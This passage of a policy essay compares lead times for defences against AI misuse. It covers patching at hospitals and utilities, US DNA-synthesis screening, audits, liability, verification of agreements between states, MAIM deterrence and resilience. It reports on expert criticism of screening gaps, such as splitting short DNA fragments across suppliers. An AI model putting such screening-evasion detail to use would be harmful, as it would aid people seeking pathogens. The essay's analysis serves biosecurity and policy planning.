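Some organisations will need much longer to prepare than others. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems and compete for security staff with banks that pay more. Training new specialists could take years. These organisations also can't install every fix at once, because a faulty update can itself shut systems down, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did worldwide in 2024.

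Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to decide whom to help first. One is to start with cloud providers and security companies, because helping them protects all their customers at once. The other is to start with energy, water, transport and communications operators, because the failure of their services would do the most damage. They would also consider recovery time, because a well-protected power grid may be back in hours while a damaged water plant could take days. They think restricting access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview achieves little unless someone also turns the model into usable tools and helps weaker organisations install them. They propose that governments fund engineers to work inside those organisations.

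DNA-synthesis screening defends against people who order genetic material to build a pathogen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that the supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks the customer before shipping. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily.

On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, which must screen orders and verify customers. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, ending about 11 October 2027.

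Deciding on the policy (d) took almost twice as long as the 11 months the policy needs to take effect. Toner took the start of the adaptation buffer to be February 2025, when OpenAI warned about novices and biological threats. That year the government withdrew the screening framework it had inherited from the Biden administration and promised a better one. The replacement came about 20 months after OpenAI's warning.

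Even that schedule may slip. A separate federal standard was due to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

The policy also has gaps that a small group could use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that it requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. It doesn't cover researchers without federal money, who presumably include most would-be attackers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it covers only new DNA-making machines, not those already in laboratories. Esvelt still welcomed the policy as a start and hopes suppliers will extend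 the checks to all their customers.

Congress could close some of these gaps. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the necessary legislation has already been drafted. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States and create a way to spot orders split between suppliers. The government would have a year after the bill became law to write the rules.

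American law can't bind every supplier abroad, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA-synthesis providers at about 34 per cent. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that many foreign suppliers might screen anyway to keep their American customers, but suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive. The lead time for protecting most people is therefore unknown and probably well over 11 months.

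The window for biology is just as uncertain. Novices in the randomised trial got no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, so the dangerous capability may not have existed then. If it still doesn't, there is more time to get screening ready than the table shows.

### Firms: audits, incident reports and liability

The Senate's DNA bill is also a rough guide to how long an audit system takes to set up. Auditors would check suppliers' records and place test orders at random times, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages. The bill's one-year deadline covers only writing the rules. An audit system for AI developers might take longer because auditors have less experience testing models than checking orders.

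Audits of AI developers could also protect people from small groups, because one company can end everyone's wait for a capability by publishing a model's weights. To help, the audit has to happen before publication. An auditor who started on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 would have had 14 days before the weights were published, so a useful system would give auditors access during development.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends outside scrutiny of AI companies' important decisions, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Incident reports come too late to prevent the first accident, but they can reduce d for the next one because officials learn of the problem sooner.

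Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, favour liability. The law would presume a company partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. Companies would have a reason to keep improving their safeguards without waiting for a regulator to specify them. Liability deters only companies that a court can make pay, and an American court would struggle to collect from Z.ai. It is unknown how long either incident reporting or liability would take to change companies' behaviour.

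### States: security, verification and deterrence

A state can steal a model as soon as it exists, so the security has to be in place before training ends. Hendrycks and colleagues say that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take years of extreme focus, and they advise against attempting it. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send their skills abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, and accept that a rival superpower may still steal them.

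Verification means checking that each party to an agreement is keeping its promises about AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) sets out some of the steps. Governments would have to agree on limits for training compute, decide which data centres to monitor, and equip those sites with controls, such as switches that disable the chips. It is not known how long this would take, but the rough deadline is 2029 or 2030, when China's chip shortage should end and inspectors would have many more Chinese-made chips to count.

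Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, or to lose control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would expect this and hold back. The rivals could start by spying and secretly degrading the training run, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally use missiles. Building a data centre deep underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as usual and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff.

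Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists, which would make the lead time zero. But they list defining the thresholds for retaliation and communicating them to rivals as unsolved problems, and they want states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so the deterrent is not fully ready. It also depends on finding the rival's project, and observers can't rule out a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips. At best, deterrence would stop a bid for dominance. A state could still get one particular capability, such as building software exploits, because no rival would risk a war over that.

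### What should come first

Biological defences against small groups most need an early start, because their slack is probably negative and a pandemic could kill more people than any other threat to civilians in the table. Faster updates for hospitals and utilities are nearly as urgent because attackers already have GLM-5.3. Security against criminals should also come early, since one public leak would shorten the time available for every defence against small groups.

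Verification of an agreement between states has the latest deadline, but if it takes five years to negotiate and build, it would be two years late even with work starting today. War between great powers could also do more harm than anything a small group is likely to do, so a small increase in the chance of war would be enough to change the order of priority.

### Denial or adaptation?

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their strategy by actor. They rely on deterrence to limit what rival states are willing to do. Because terrorists are less predictable, the strategy limits what they are able to do by tracking AI chips, keeping dangerous weights secret and building safeguards into models. They compare this to nuclear weapons, where rivals who distrusted each other still cooperated to keep uranium away from terrorists.

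Toner wrote her essay in reply to this. She shares the fear that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but she prefers a temporary buffer to permanent denial. She expects permanent denial to become more invasive and less effective as the amount of compute needed falls.

In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Toner is open to all three parts of the strategy as temporary measures. When she questions other supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two for open releases, along with protection against Chinese theft. Some of them worry more about AI escaping human control than about terrorists, she says, but think terrorism sounds more respectable. She thinks this makes them less credible, because the public hears them argue for permanent controls that they don't want.

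Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that some systems may never adapt. The software that runs critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades, because operators can't shut it down for an update or the company that wrote it no longer exists. A two-year delay would not help these systems much. But Toner doesn't expect adaptation to be complete, so this is a good reply only to people who do.

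Chip tracking does least against the people it is meant to stop, because they can download a model and rent the few chips they need. The parts of the strategy that help against small groups are keeping weights secure and agreeing not to publish the most dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as good as expert virologists. The ban could work for as long as every developer able to build such models obeyed it. Chip tracking would add little until small groups could afford to train these models themselves.

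Toner doesn't apply her argument to frontier targets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she called it reasonable to try to stop a rival from accumulating large numbers of the most advanced chips if the aim is to limit its most advanced AI. She finds controls on chipmaking machines easier to defend, because a country that can't buy ASML's machines has no other supplier. She thinks chip controls make less sense as a way to weaken an army, since a drone carries a much smaller chip than a data centre uses.

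Her other exception is loss of control over AI systems. People have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The slack rule helps little here, because nobody knows what the defence would be or how long it would take to build.

### Resilience as the priority

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner. They think restrictions can delay widespread access by a few months at most, so governments should focus mostly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. A policy that relies on restrictions could fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models, and an unprepared society would then suffer more.

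Their main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer.

The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a person has to turn the faults a fuzzer finds into attacks, while GLM-5.3 can sometimes do that by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier changes were painful. When computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the next change to be smooth either, and they name schools, hospitals and small government agencies among those at risk.

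A few months can still be valuable if a defence takes about that long to put in place. Glasswing's participants had 143 days before GLM-5.3's release, more than three times the median patching time. The same months are worth much less to a hospital that needs years to train its staff. That is a reason to start building resilience early, but it doesn't count against keeping a model private in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run.

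They explain the lack of investment by the number of people who have to cooperate. Resilience needs laws, money and work by many agencies, companies and local governments, but a president can restrict an AI company with a single order, and the cost falls on the company that built the technology. The slow start to DNA screening fits this explanation. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency in charge has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money for it.

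Bernardi and colleagues suggest looking for defences at each stage of an attack. Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. For an attack on a power grid, they suggest international agreements to prosecute attackers, AI tools that find and patch flaws, and backup power for hospitals. Society would identify a risk, choose a response, measure how well it worked and start again.

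The framework helps explain why the measure to build first depends on the actor, though it leaves the choice open. Threats of punishment can help deter a firm with assets or a state with cities to protect. They do little against anonymous groups or people willing to die, so governments have to rely on making materials harder to get and targets harder to damage. Remedies are especially useful when slack is negative, because backup power keeps a hospital running whatever caused the blackout. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may be permanent, in which case a remedy would come too late.

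### When attack is easier than defence

The slack rule assumes that a defence exists. If nobody knows how to build one, L has no limit, and no window is long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues think this may be true of biology. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can spread around the world while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many existing viruses have no cure.

Screening can't remove this imbalance because an attacker needs to succeed only once. ChinaTalk warns that a system can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically. If attackers placed 1,000 dangerous orders and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 63 per cent. Screening would still stop nearly all the orders and might lead the police to some of the people who placed them.

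Software is a more mixed case. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated programs such as Chrome can hold up well, but they expect attackers to keep their advantage when they target critical infrastructure. They would let a technology spread freely where defenders have the advantage, and restrict it where attackers have the advantage and could cause catastrophic harm. But one model can write both a browser exploit and an attack on a water plant, so a developer can't publish it for one purpose only.

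For biology, Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict access to the most capable models and let virologists use them after identity checks. Toner would invest in defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment and better outbreak detection. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker still needs after getting advice from an AI model. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

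A government could do all of these at once. Protective equipment is probably the best early purchase, because it works against many airborne diseases and doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. But none of the proposals removes the risk that even a well-prepared country would lose many people before a vaccine arrived. Anyone who finds that risk unacceptable has to consider making the controls last much longer.

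### The cost to liberty of longer controls

Controls that keep a fixed capability out of reach for decades will eventually have to cover ordinary computers. This is more intrusive than controlling uranium, because inspectors can watch a nuclear power station without watching everyone who uses its electricity. Computers are general-purpose, and it is hard to tell a dangerous use from a harmless one without looking at what the owner is doing.

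The writer Scott Alexander thinks people exaggerate this danger. His Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and either government could eventually halt the chips. Alexander compares this to the rules for addictive medicines, which inconvenience doctors and patients but have not created a police state. He also points out that the Trump administration introduced several similar checks on chip buyers in January 2026 with little public protest.

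Plan A would leave existing phones and laptops alone. It estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments would limit and tax it, or require the devices to use chips that can't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

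That estimate is reassuring if the aim is to match the frontier, but much less so if the aim is a fixed capability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model as good as today's best will need only an 81st of the compute after four years. By the same reasoning, someone could then train it on 0.06 to 0.12 per cent of today's devices. Plan A would also require companies to publish their algorithms so that no single company could dominate, but this would help secret projects too. Governments could slow the improvement by restricting research, but they would then have to control what scientists may publish.

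Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander accepts as one definite loss of freedom. He thinks such models may be too expensive to give away by then, but he worries that a government might adopt the ban without the parts of the plan that spread power.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about where such powers lead. They are most wary of measures that act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who are not responsible for it and bypass the usual democratic process. They would expect supporters of strict controls to say in advance how far they would go, such as whether they would license every new model or limit where researchers can travel. Their own approach also affects innocent people, since biologists must prove their identity before buying DNA, but it applies the checks to a few dangerous materials and leaves most computers unrestricted.

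Plan A does not include searching people's computers for models they already have, so anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep it. To take it away, governments would have to inspect private machines or control which programs those machines can run, in every country where someone had kept a copy.
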